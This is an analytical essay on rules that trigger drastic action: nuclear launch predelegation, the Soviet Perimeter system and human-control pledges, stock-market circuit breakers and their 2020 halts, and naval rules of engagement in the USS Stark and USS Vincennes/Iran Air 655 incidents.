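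Locks can defeat predelegation, since a commander cannot use his authority without the codes. The grantor can give the codes to the few commanders who hold the authority and withhold them from everyone below, so that the lock enforces the limit on further delegation. This arrangement fails if all the code holders die together. US missile submarines had no such locks during the Cold War, mainly because a submarine might lose contact with shore. The Navy instead required several officers to act together.

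A lock also works only if its code is handled properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the locks did not provide the control they were installed for.

### Secrecy and what remains censored

Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the instructions to leak and feared that allies would then demand restrictions or even expel US forces. This fear explains much of the secrecy but doesn't justify it, because allied governments had good reason to want a say in nuclear use on their territory.

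The air-defense authority leaked almost at once. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defenses, told *U.S. News and World Report* that the president had approved the use of any weapon against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody." The broader authority stayed hidden much longer. During the 1964 election campaign Johnson publicly denied that any such arrangement existed, and he did not correct himself when Bundy advised him to make a statement. Ellsberg made public claims about it in the 1970s and historians referred to it in the 1980s, but the first documents came out only in March 1998, heavily censored. The detailed instructions came out in 2001.

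Officials who knew the orders were dangerous could correct them only in private. Nobody in Congress or the press could ask why China was on the target list. Burr found that even people writing top-secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear communications could not discuss the advance authorizations, though these were an obvious part of their subject.

Much of the record is still secret. A Pentagon official objected to full release of Eisenhower's instructions, apparently because some passages relate to war plans still in effect. Censors withheld several entire pages of the orders to individual commanders and most of the 1964 text. The State Department's printed version of Johnson's *Notes of Meeting* (1968), taken by a White House aide who shared the president's surname, kept Rostow's remark about danger but omitted the three changes he was talking about.

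The public record also does not show whether Richard Nixon altered the instructions or whether any predelegation survives. Blair's research indicates that predelegation continued at least through the late 1980s. In 1998 the White House refused to comment, while other sources told reporters that some elements still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

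A government can keep codes, locations and target lists secret and still disclose that an authority exists, what kind of event activates it, and who reviews it. Stock exchanges publish their rules in full because traders need to know them, and an armed force has no such reason to publish its own. But whether to predelegate nuclear authority was a constitutional question as well as a military one, and secrecy kept voters from having a say in it.

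### Machines in the chain: Perimeter and North Korea

The Soviet Union automated part of the transfer of launch authority. Its Perimeter system, often called the "Dead Hand," went on duty in 1985. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. It then monitored their communication links with the forces and used sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew could launch command rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting orders to the remaining missiles. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, said that its designers had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

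Perimeter therefore applied much the same test as Eisenhower's instructions, that the president was out of reach and an attack was under way, but it required separate physical evidence of the attack. Someone also had to switch it on beforehand, so that a broken cable in peacetime would not start the process. Both requirements were improvements on treating silence as evidence of an attack. The system's weakness was that the few duty officers at the end of the chain would have had little way of checking the machine's conclusion and strong reason to believe it. Russian commanders have said that the system still exists, but outsiders cannot verify its current design.

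North Korea published its rules for nuclear use in a law adopted in September 2022. The law gives its leader, Kim Jong Un, sole power to decide on nuclear use, but if an enemy attack endangers the command system over the nuclear forces, a strike follows "automatically and immediately" according to a plan made in advance. The trigger is vague, because an enemy could endanger a command system by cutting a cable or hacking a computer without killing anyone. It also does not require the enemy to have used a nuclear weapon. In September 2023 the country added its policy of building up nuclear forces to its constitution, which made the policy harder to reverse but did not clarify how the automatic strike would work.

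"Automatic" might mean that a computer sends the launch signal, or that officers have orders to fire without waiting for Kim. Outsiders can't tell which from the law's text. Officers might hesitate after a limited strike on one radio station, while a machine programmed to follow the law's wording would not.

### Whose hand is on the decision

In November 2024 in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US had already committed, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy by law that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out such a decision. Unlike the posture review, which a new administration can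 replace, the statute stays in force until Congress changes it. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. That pledge limits when China's leaders may decide to use them but doesn't specify how the decision is made.

The sentence agreed in Lima rules out a machine that launches on its own but still allows predelegation, because an admiral acting on a secret letter and a duty officer in the Perimeter bunker are both human. The American wording is narrower because it refers to the president's decision, but a president who signed an authorization years earlier has arguably already made that decision. Governments that want to exclude these arrangements would have to state which human must decide, and when.

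### Deterrence against the risk of a mistake

Supporters of predelegation argue that it deters a "decapitating" attack, one that kills the people who could order retaliation. An enemy might be tempted to fire a few missiles at Washington if that could prevent all US nuclear retaliation, but would gain very little by killing the president if commanders elsewhere could still retaliate. Even Ellsberg, a fierce critic of the American system, accepted this. In a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association, he wrote that without authority outside Washington there would be "no real basis for nuclear deterrence."

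Yarynich also argued that a leader can wait when radar shows incoming missiles if he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies. Otherwise, he may expect to lose his forces and authority within minutes and launch in response to a false alarm.

Yarynich's argument requires only that the leader know about the arrangement. Deterrence requires the enemy to know about it, or at least suspect it, so Eisenhower's secrecy undercut the main benefit of what he had signed. Soviet planners may have guessed, especially after Partridge's interview, but that possibility was a weak basis for a policy that carried such a large risk.

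Critics argue that delegating authority creates a risk every day but helps only in a rare event. An authorized commander can mistake an accident for an attack, as McNamara feared, and a commander without authority can believe that he has it. The 1968 orders show that commanders could also destroy a country that had done nothing, even while following their instructions exactly.

The time test also gives different results for the two main uses, air defense and retaliation. An air-defense commander who waits for the president loses the chance to stop the bomber. A commander who waits before retaliating loses much less, provided that his weapons will survive, because the attack has already happened and a second strike will not undo it. A government with submarines that an enemy can't find can wait hours or days for a surviving successor to take charge. The Carter and Reagan administrations developed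 elaborate plans to preserve the line of succession, and Burr suggests that these may have replaced predelegation. Such plans carry a smaller risk of error than predelegation, because they add successors without increasing the number of people who can order a strike now. For any government whose forces can survive a first strike, succession planning seems the better way to deal with the fear of decapitation.

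## Setting a trigger that can be measured: stock-market circuit breakers

Eisenhower's officials argued for years about what counted as an attack, and the commanders who held the authority still had to judge each case. A stock exchange has an easier task because everyone can read a share index. American regulators still reset the trigger for market-wide trading halts three times between 1988 and 2012, because they had often set it at the wrong level.

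### The American rule and one day under it

Under the current American rule, trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) below the previous day's close. A 20% fall (Level 3) stops trading until the next day. Levels 1 and 2 have no effect from 3:25 p.m. until the 4 p.m. close, so that the market can finish the day in an orderly way. If the index closed at 3,000, the next day's triggers would be 2,790, 2,610 and 2,400.

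These triggers first stopped the market on Monday, March 9, 2020. The exchanges later reconstructed the day in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Over the weekend, news about the coronavirus had worsened and oil prices had collapsed. Overnight, futures on the S&P 500 fell 5%, the most the CME then allowed. At 7 a.m. and again at 8 a.m., the system that distributes US share prices calculated the day's three trigger values from Friday's close. From 9:30 it received a new index value every second.

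At 9:34:13 the index crossed the 7% line. The system sent out a breach message, and the listing exchanges then sent more than 9,000 halt messages, one for each stock. Exchange staff and regulators were already on a conference call, but the stock exchanges' halt did not depend on their approval. At 9:49:13 the exchanges began the auctions that match waiting buy and sell orders before ordinary trading resumes. The index recovered to 5.5% below Friday's close, later fell to 8.01% below it, and finished the day down 7.6%. The second fall past 7% did not trigger another halt because Level 1 can stop the market only once a day.

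The trigger was about four minutes late. Connault (2020), writing for the stock exchange IEX, explains that the index uses a stock's previous closing price until its first regular trade of the day. Three seconds after the opening, 169 of the 369 index stocks listed on the NYSE had not traded, partly because the NYSE runs its opening auctions with some manual steps. With about a third of its stocks still at Friday's prices, the index was down 5.6%. A fund that tracks the index had already been down 7% at about 9:10. Connault calculates that the halt would have come at 9:30:01 if the index had used current prices for every stock.

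Single stocks have a separate trigger, called Limit Up-Limit Down. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) summarize the American design in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a study for the European Union's markets regulator. Each stock has a price band around its average price over the preceding five minutes, usually 5%, 10% or 20% wide on each side, with wider bands for very cheap stocks. A stock averaging $40 with a 5% band can trade between $38 and $42. If the best quoted price stays outside the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. The bands used to double in width around the opening and the close, but in February 2020 the exchanges ended the doubling for the first 15 minutes of the day.

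Because the band moves with the price, it catches sudden jumps but not slow slides. A stock that lost 1% every five minutes would stay inside its band and be down about 45% after five hours. The market-wide trigger is measured from the previous day's close, so it catches a slow slide but not a 6% plunge in one minute.

### How the trigger changed after 1987

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that disorder had in effect halted the market, and that planned halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure." According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, supporters of planned halts thought a time-out might keep prices from overshooting, but did not expect it to change the direction of prices.

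The first rule, in October 1988, stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400.

| Rule approved | First trigger | Second trigger | Third trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12% at the time) | 400 points (19%) | None |
| 1997 | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) | None |
| 1998 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 2012 | 7% | 13% | 20% |

A threshold set in points becomes a smaller percentage of the index as prices rise. By July 1996, 250 points was only 4.5% of the Dow. Nobody had decided to make the trigger more sensitive, but a percentage fall less than half the size of the original one could now stop the market. The SEC approved higher thresholds early in 1997 and said it would work with the markets to re-examine them at least once a year.

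The first halt came nine months later, before any yearly review was due. On October 27, 1997, the Dow reached the 350-point trigger at 2:36 p.m., down 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the index had fallen another 200 points and set off the second trigger. Because this was the last hour of trading, the market closed for the day. SEC staff found that the Dow had fallen at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little sign that buyers had disappeared. They suggested that the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling after the first halt.

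In April 1998 the exchanges began setting the triggers as percentages, which they converted into points once a quarter. The new first trigger of 10% was too high to halt trading in the Flash Crash of May 2010, when prices fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes. In 2012 the SEC approved the present levels, replaced the Dow, which covers only 30 companies, with the broader S&P 500, and had the trigger values recalculated every day.

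The 2012 version was the pilot that the exchanges kept extending. It had no results until March 2020, when it halted trading four times in ten days. An end date suits an authorization that people use every week, but when one may go unused for years, exercises have to supply some of the evidence. While preparing a test in 2019, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a 20% halt, and by March 2020 they had agreed on one procedure.

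### China's rule of January 2016

China's market-wide rule took effect on January 1, 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On January 4, the first trading day, the index hit both thresholds. It hit both again on January 7, soon after the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that week.

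The two Chinese thresholds were too close together, as New York's had been in October 1997. After the first halt, at 5% down, a further drop of 2.1% would shut the market until the next day, so an investor who wanted to sell had good reason to hurry when trading resumed. The equivalent drop in New York in 1997 was 2.8%. Under the current American rule, the index must fall another 6.5% after the first halt to reach the second, and another 8% after that to end the day.

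Hui Chen, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also faults the level of the first threshold. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that Chinese share prices ordinarily move more than American ones, so China needed a wider band than the United States but chose a narrower one. Guillaumie and colleagues suggest that the timing may have hurt too, since the regulator published exact new thresholds when investors were already nervous.

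*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studies a small group of Chinese stocks that rose to their own daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. Both findings fit the criticism of the design, but the rule operated on only four trading days, in a market that was already falling, so nobody can tell how much of the damage it caused.

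### The four American halts of March 2020

All four halts in March 2020 were at Level 1.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The rule worked mechanically. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. About 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them.

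It is harder to establish whether the halts calmed anyone. The MWCB Working Group, made up of the exchanges with advisers from six large investment and trading firms, compared the four days with January 2020 and with the other turbulent days between February 24 and May 1. It measured how much the quoted price of a typical stock moved from one second to the next, and found that this volatility subsided after the halts. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without harming it. According to its summary, volatility settled near January's level, but in the detailed results this was true only of exchange-traded funds. The volatility of shares settled at the level of the surrounding turbulent weeks.

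The SEC accepted that the halts had done no apparent harm but called the evidence on volatility inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with what followed. American share prices also move most at the start of the day and then settle, with or without a halt. After some of the halts, volatility rose in certain smaller stocks.

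The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, reached a more favorable conclusion in May 2022, in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Its researchers compared detailed trading records from before and after the halts for stocks near the bottom of the S&P 500 and others just outside it. After the halts, returns stabilized, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. However, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in one stock. The two groups of stocks did not differ significantly, which indicates that index membership made little difference. This comparison can't show what would have happened without a halt, because the halts stopped trading in both groups.

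A difference-in-differences study tries to solve that problem by subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group, which removes the effect of anything that moved both equally. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* applies this method to records of individual trades and finds that, just after reopening, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, and buyers came back, especially for the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts were stabilizing on balance. That seems reasonable if the purpose is to bring buyers back, but doubtful if the purpose is a quieter market in the next few minutes.

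There is much more data on halts in single instruments. Guillaumie and colleagues examined halts between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 instruments on European exchanges. After halts, volatility was significantly lower and prices adjusted to new information just as well as before, although the gap between buying and selling prices widened. They also found what they call a "hidden" circuit breaker. When a stock's main exchange halted it, smaller exchanges could still trade it, but there was little activity on them while investors waited for the main exchange to set a price. A halt can therefore stop activity in places its rule does not cover.

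These results don't transfer easily to a market-wide halt. An investor who can't sell one stock can still sell others, but in a market-wide halt they can't sell any. In Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020), a source at a European exchange said that single-stock halts had worked well but that market-wide ones could increase uncertainty.

### The magnet effect in theory and in data

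Critics have long suspected that a known threshold pulls the price toward it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea by comparing a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, investors hold shares partly because they can sell them when news arrives. A halt would prevent them from selling, so shares become riskier to hold as the price nears the threshold, and some investors sell early. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings it closer to the threshold and gives the remaining holders more reason to sell.

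Rising volatility would make a halt more likely even if nobody pushed the price down. Suppose an index is 1 percentage point above its trigger and moves at random, with no trend. The chance that it touches the trigger within an hour is 2Φ(−d/σ), where d is the distance to the trigger, σ is the standard deviation of the index's movement over an hour, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If σ is 1 point, the chance is about 32%, and if nervous trading doubles σ to 2 points, it rises to about 62%.

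Chen and colleagues then looked for the pattern in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring at each moment how far the market was from its nearest trigger. As the model predicts, when that distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises, and trading increased. But a market close to a 7% fall has usually had terrible news, and it would probably be volatile even without a circuit breaker. Unlike the model, the futures data don't allow a comparison of the same market with and without one.

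The MWCB Working Group rejected the magnet effect for the 7% and 13% triggers because the index kept falling after each halt, to lows unrelated to either threshold. That argument is weak, because the theory concerns the approach to a trigger and doesn't predict that prices will stop there. The near misses are better evidence. On March 11 the index fell 6.07% before turning back, and on March 16 it came within a percentage point of the 13% trigger. A very strong magnet effect would have pulled the index to the trigger on both days. The World Federation of Exchanges also found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rushing to sell.

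Part of the disagreement arises because most of the favorable findings describe trading after a halt, while the model predicts problems before one. A halt could therefore speed up a fall and still help the market recover. March 2020 also provided little evidence about how traders behave as the market nears a trigger. On March 9 the index fell 7% in four minutes, but it was mostly catching up with prices that had already fallen before the opening, so traders who could see a halt coming had little to gain by rushing to trade before it. The market slid toward the trigger in the middle of the day only on March 18, over about two hours, and one day is little evidence against a theory.

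The length of the halt probably matters too. The model's investors sell because they fear being stuck with their shares, and a 15-minute halt sticks them only briefly. China's second trigger could lock them in overnight, and the American one at 20% would do the same. No market data exist for that level, and the Working Group drew no conclusion about it. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found mixed results in the wider research, most of which covers single stocks or futures because market-wide halts are so rare. On this evidence, a drafter should take the magnet effect seriously where the thresholds are tight or the halt is long, and worry less about it where the threshold is wide and the halt is short.

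Even a perfect test would not settle whether the halts are worth having. Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), investors as a whole gain from a circuit breaker in the model if much of the trading is irrational speculation, and lose if most of it serves to share risk.

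### Drafting a measurable trigger

A trigger should use a quantity that is hard to distort and close to the harm the rule is meant to prevent. The exchanges considered using a traded fund or future, which would have avoided the stale prices of March 9, but stayed with an index because a burst of orders can move a single product. On December 21, 2020, the main S&P 500 fund jumped from about $365 to $378.46 and fell back to $367.50 in less than a second. One company calculates the index. Although the company runs three separate data centers, the Working Group called the calculation a single point of failure and recommended an independent calculation.

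A fall in price is also only a proxy for panic. Guillaumie and colleagues distinguish volatility caused by new information from volatility caused by uninformed or frightened trading. A pause can help with the second kind but only delays the adjustment to the first, and an index falls the same way in both cases. Chen proposes that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading, and *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a model that a trigger based on volatility weakens the magnet effect. With such refinements, however, fewer people can predict what the rule will do. Winkelmann (2025), who studied S&P 500 futures, describes the choice as one between simple, transparent rules and prices that reflect news without delay.

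After March 2020, a task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms faced a smaller version of this choice when it considered starting the triggers later in the morning, for example at 9:45, or requiring a larger fall in the first minutes. Several members had at first questioned halts so soon after the opening, but their views changed as more halts occurred. The task force recommended keeping the simple rule because the first minutes are often the most volatile and traders had just learned how the rule worked.

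Thresholds should be relative to normal conditions. The 250-point threshold set in 1988 became too easy to trigger as the market rose, even though the rule's wording had not changed. A utility that cut off part of its network after 50 unusual commands an hour would have the same problem once its traffic had tripled. When a rule has several stages, the thresholds should be far enough apart for people to use the pause between them, and the most severe response should come last, at a threshold well beyond the others.

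If the trigger is published, traders can sell before the market reaches it, but they can also prepare to buy when the market reopens. Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence on which effect is larger. Publishing the trigger is riskier for a network defender, because an intruder who knew the exact confidence level at which the software acts would stay just below it. The utility could therefore publish the kind of event and the permitted response, and show the confidence level only to its auditors and regulator.

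An automatic end to the response is as useful as an automatic start. Nobody has to make the difficult decision to reopen the market during a panic, because auctions begin automatically after 15 minutes. The auctions also test whether there are buyers before trading resumes. Since October 2020 the CME has reopened its S&P 500 futures five minutes before shares, which gives traders an early indication of the price. Connault doubts that computers need 15 minutes for this, but during the halt on March 9 he saw batches of orders vanish all at once, which looked like people stepping in.

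Such a crude trigger is tolerable because a pause is a mild response. An unnecessary halt delays investors by 15 minutes, and the exchanges can cancel trades that go through despite it. A halt still harms anyone who urgently needs cash, and the harm grows with its length. The American rule therefore halts trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall but closes the market for the day only after a 20% fall.

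## Setting a trigger that needs judgment: rules of engagement

A 7% fall in a stock index can be measured directly, but a warship's crew often can't tell from any single instrument whether an approaching aircraft is attacking, patrolling or carrying passengers. Armed forces therefore use triggers that a person has to interpret. American crews in the Persian Gulf misjudged this twice within 14 months, wrongly holding fire in May 1987 and wrongly shooting in July 1988.

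### What the rules allow

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2005 version of the US Standing Rules of Engagement defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that those forces have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and commanders judge whether force is imminent from the facts they have at the time.

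Either trigger meets the necessity requirement. Proportionality allows commanders to use more force than the attacker did, but only as much as it takes to end the threat. They should give a warning if time allows. They have a duty as well as a right to defend their units, and headquarters cannot take that right away.

Once a senior authority has declared an enemy force hostile, a crew may attack any member of that force on sight and only has to identify it correctly. Without such a declaration, a crew that identifies an aircraft as belonging to an unfriendly country must also conclude that it is attacking or about to attack before firing on it.

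Air defenders receive a further instruction, the weapons control order, which a commander can change as the danger changes.

| Order | When a crew may fire | What this means for an unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defense or on a specific order | Safe unless it attacks or is about to |
| Weapons tight | Only at targets positively identified as hostile | Safe until someone establishes that it is hostile |
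| Weapons free | At any target not positively identified as friendly | The crew may shoot it down |

Self-defense is still allowed under all three. "Free" makes sense where no friendly or civilian aircraft are flying, because a false alarm then wastes little more than a missile, but it would be reckless over a busy airway.

### The Stark, and the rules that followed

In 1987 Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships in the Gulf, where the US Navy was protecting shipping. On the evening of May 17, the crew of a US radar aircraft told the frigate USS Stark about an Iraqi fighter. The Stark's crew radioed the fighter but never fired at it. The fighter launched two missiles at the ship, killing 37 sailors. Iraq called the attack a mistake.

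The Navy's inquiry concluded that the existing rules had already allowed the Stark to defend herself before the first hit, and the Navy removed her captain from command. Officials revised the rules anyway. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that the revision clarified that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at and had "an unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people." In September 1987 the United States also warned aircraft in the region to monitor the distress frequencies, because a pilot who ignored a challenge might come under fire.

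The authority then grew to cover neutral merchant ships. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, explains that American warships could at first fire only to defend themselves, and could discourage attacks on neutral merchant ships only by maneuvering aggressively. After a battle with Iran's navy on April 18, 1988, President Ronald Reagan let them engage Iranian warships caught attacking neutral ships, but not retaliate once an attack was over.

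The cruiser USS Vincennes arrived in the Gulf in May 1988, and her crew had practiced the new rules in three exercises that month. They had received warnings that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by its air force and airlines, and that Iran might attack around the July 4 holiday.

### From take-off to missile launch

On the morning of July 3, the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. At 9:47 a.m. Bahrain time, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, with 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Distances are in nautical miles.

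| Time | Recorded position of the airliner | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | 47 miles away | The radar detected it, and an operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 9:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew sent the first radio warning |
| 9:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reported a possible F-14 |
| 9:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told headquarters that it intended to fire at 20 miles |
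| 9:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, held fire |
| 9:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Shortly afterwards, the captain began to hear that the aircraft was descending |
| 9:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship launched two missiles, which hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

Everyone on board died. The missiles struck 7 minutes and 8 seconds after the radar first detected the plane. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

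Rogers did ask permission. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander in Bahrain, agreed that the ship could engage but told Rogers to warn the aircraft first. Less had no live data link to the cruiser and could not check whether the contact was an F-14, so this second human approval added no new information. Around the same time, an officer in the ship's control room noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

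Aegis, the cruiser's radar and weapons system, has automatic modes, but people made this decision and controlled the launch at every step. Rogers turned the firing key. The missile operator asked for spoken confirmation of the order, received it, and pressed the button that authorized the launch.

### What the tapes showed and what the crew reported

The ship's tapes describe a normal airliner. The crew described a fighter making an attack.

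| | Recorded data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A civilian code, 6760 | Also a military code associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Position | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its center | Leaving its route for an attack position |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The device that reads these codes listens at a range its operator sets. The operator who selected the airliner at take-off left the range unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so he was still listening to Bandar Abbas as the plane flew away. Radio signals traveled unusually far over the water that day, so a military aircraft parked at the airport could have answered. The ship's main computer never recorded a military code from the airliner. A sailor also checked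 the airline schedule but failed to find the flight, which Cox attributes partly to the darkened room, a time-zone difference and the late departure.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that one operator, already convinced that he was tracking an F-14, unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment." Fogarty also thought that someone might have confused range with altitude. The figure of 7,800 feet matches the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea.

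Rogers had a different explanation, based on track numbers, the labels that ships' computers give to radar contacts. The Vincennes first labeled the airliner 4474, then adopted 4131, the number used by a nearby frigate, USS Sides. According to Cox, the computers reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending toward its carrier, so when Rogers asked about 4474, he received an accurate description of the jet instead of the airliner. Dotterway (1992), in the Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, compared the recorded data with witnesses' memories and also favored this explanation.

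Fogarty concluded that no such mix-up between the ships had occurred, but his own timeline shows that a fire-control operator called up track 4474 for five seconds at 9:52, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. That is much closer than the airliner's speed to the 445 knots the crew reported. A mix-up seems quite plausible as the source of the speed report, but it cannot explain why Rogers told headquarters a minute earlier that he intended to fire.

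On either account, the correct altitude was available on the consoles. The large screens in front of Rogers could not display it, so he depended on what people told him. His air-warfare adviser had a readout on his own console, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown the aircraft climbing. There was time for that look even with less than a minute to decide. The adviser did not look, and later said he had no reason to doubt the operators.

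### The captain's criteria

Rogers gave the investigators a list of sixteen considerations, one of which censors removed. Some concerned the background: the F-14s at Bandar Abbas, the Iranian fighters that had flown during the April battle, and the holiday warning. Others accurately described the aircraft, which was heading for his ship, did not answer, and was off the center of the airway and lower than the airliners he was used to. The rest, including the descent, the military code and the move into an attack position, came from mistaken reports.

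The accurate observations were weak evidence because they also fit an airliner. An observation changes the odds of an attack only if attackers and harmless aircraft would produce it at different rates. If nine in ten attackers would ignore the radio, and so would nine in ten airliners that had just left Bandar Abbas, silence does not help tell them apart. Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with take-off and two air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. Seven of the ten warnings that Cox counts went out on the military distress frequency. The ship also aimed its fire-control radar at the plane, a warning that airliners normally have no equipment to detect.

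The crew's recent experience may have misled them too. In the month before the shootdown, American ships had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial. But the ships challenged only aircraft that someone had already found suspicious, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control in a single week that July.

Evidence that the plane was harmless counted for little. Crowe argued, correctly, that an attacker might send a civilian code or fly in an airway to confuse its target, and Iranian military aircraft had done both. But if every sign of an airliner could also be a disguise, an airliner has almost no way to show that it is harmless. Fogarty considered altitude one of the best signs of harmless intent and wrote that ships would probably not treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat. Flight 655 was making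 a short trip at an assigned altitude of 14,000 feet, so it would not have flown that high.

The label "unknown, assumed enemy" had a similar effect. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 report, because Rogers had to treat a possible enemy like an actual one. The United States had not declared Iran's air force hostile, so under the rules even a real F-14 was a lawful target only if it showed signs that it was about to attack. The crew effectively treated the unidentified aircraft as they would under "weapons free," as if it had to prove it was not hostile.

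David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, had much the same radar picture and also understood the contact to be an F-14, but he judged it no threat because it was climbing, slow and sending out no radar signals, and because F-14s had no record of attacking ships. (Cox writes that Carlson took it for an airliner, but by Carlson's own account he learned that only afterwards.) He did not tell Rogers that he saw no threat, because he assumed that the crew of a better-equipped cruiser must know something he did not.

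### The official conclusions and the critics

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, that the engagement was within the rules, and that nobody deserved punishment. He found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He also blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly low over a battle. Crist criticized the adviser for not checking the altitude and thought the last report of a descent might have been decisive, but Crowe doubted that it was. Crist gave the adviser a letter of censure, which the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, ordered withdrawn.

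The changes that followed mostly concerned equipment and people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci said the Navy would modify its displays and give operators psychological tests. Fogarty also recommended clearer radio warnings, new airline routes and more training around civilian traffic, but no change to the rules of engagement.

Outsiders can't easily judge that recommendation, because censors deleted almost all of the rules from the public version, along with the order under which the operator applied the "assumed enemy" label. If that order required the label for any unidentified aircraft leaving the Iranian coast, its wording is partly to blame, but if the operator had a choice, the crew's reading of it is more to blame.

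The main criticism of the report is that it began its analysis too late in the encounter. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that Rogers created much of the time pressure himself. He had raced toward the gunboats for half an hour after one of them fired on his helicopter. At about 9:40 he crossed into Iranian territorial waters, which the public report did not mention. He received permission to fire on the boats at 9:41, on the grounds that they were approaching, but the ship's data show that they turned toward him only at 9:42. Crowe disclosed that time to Congress four years later.

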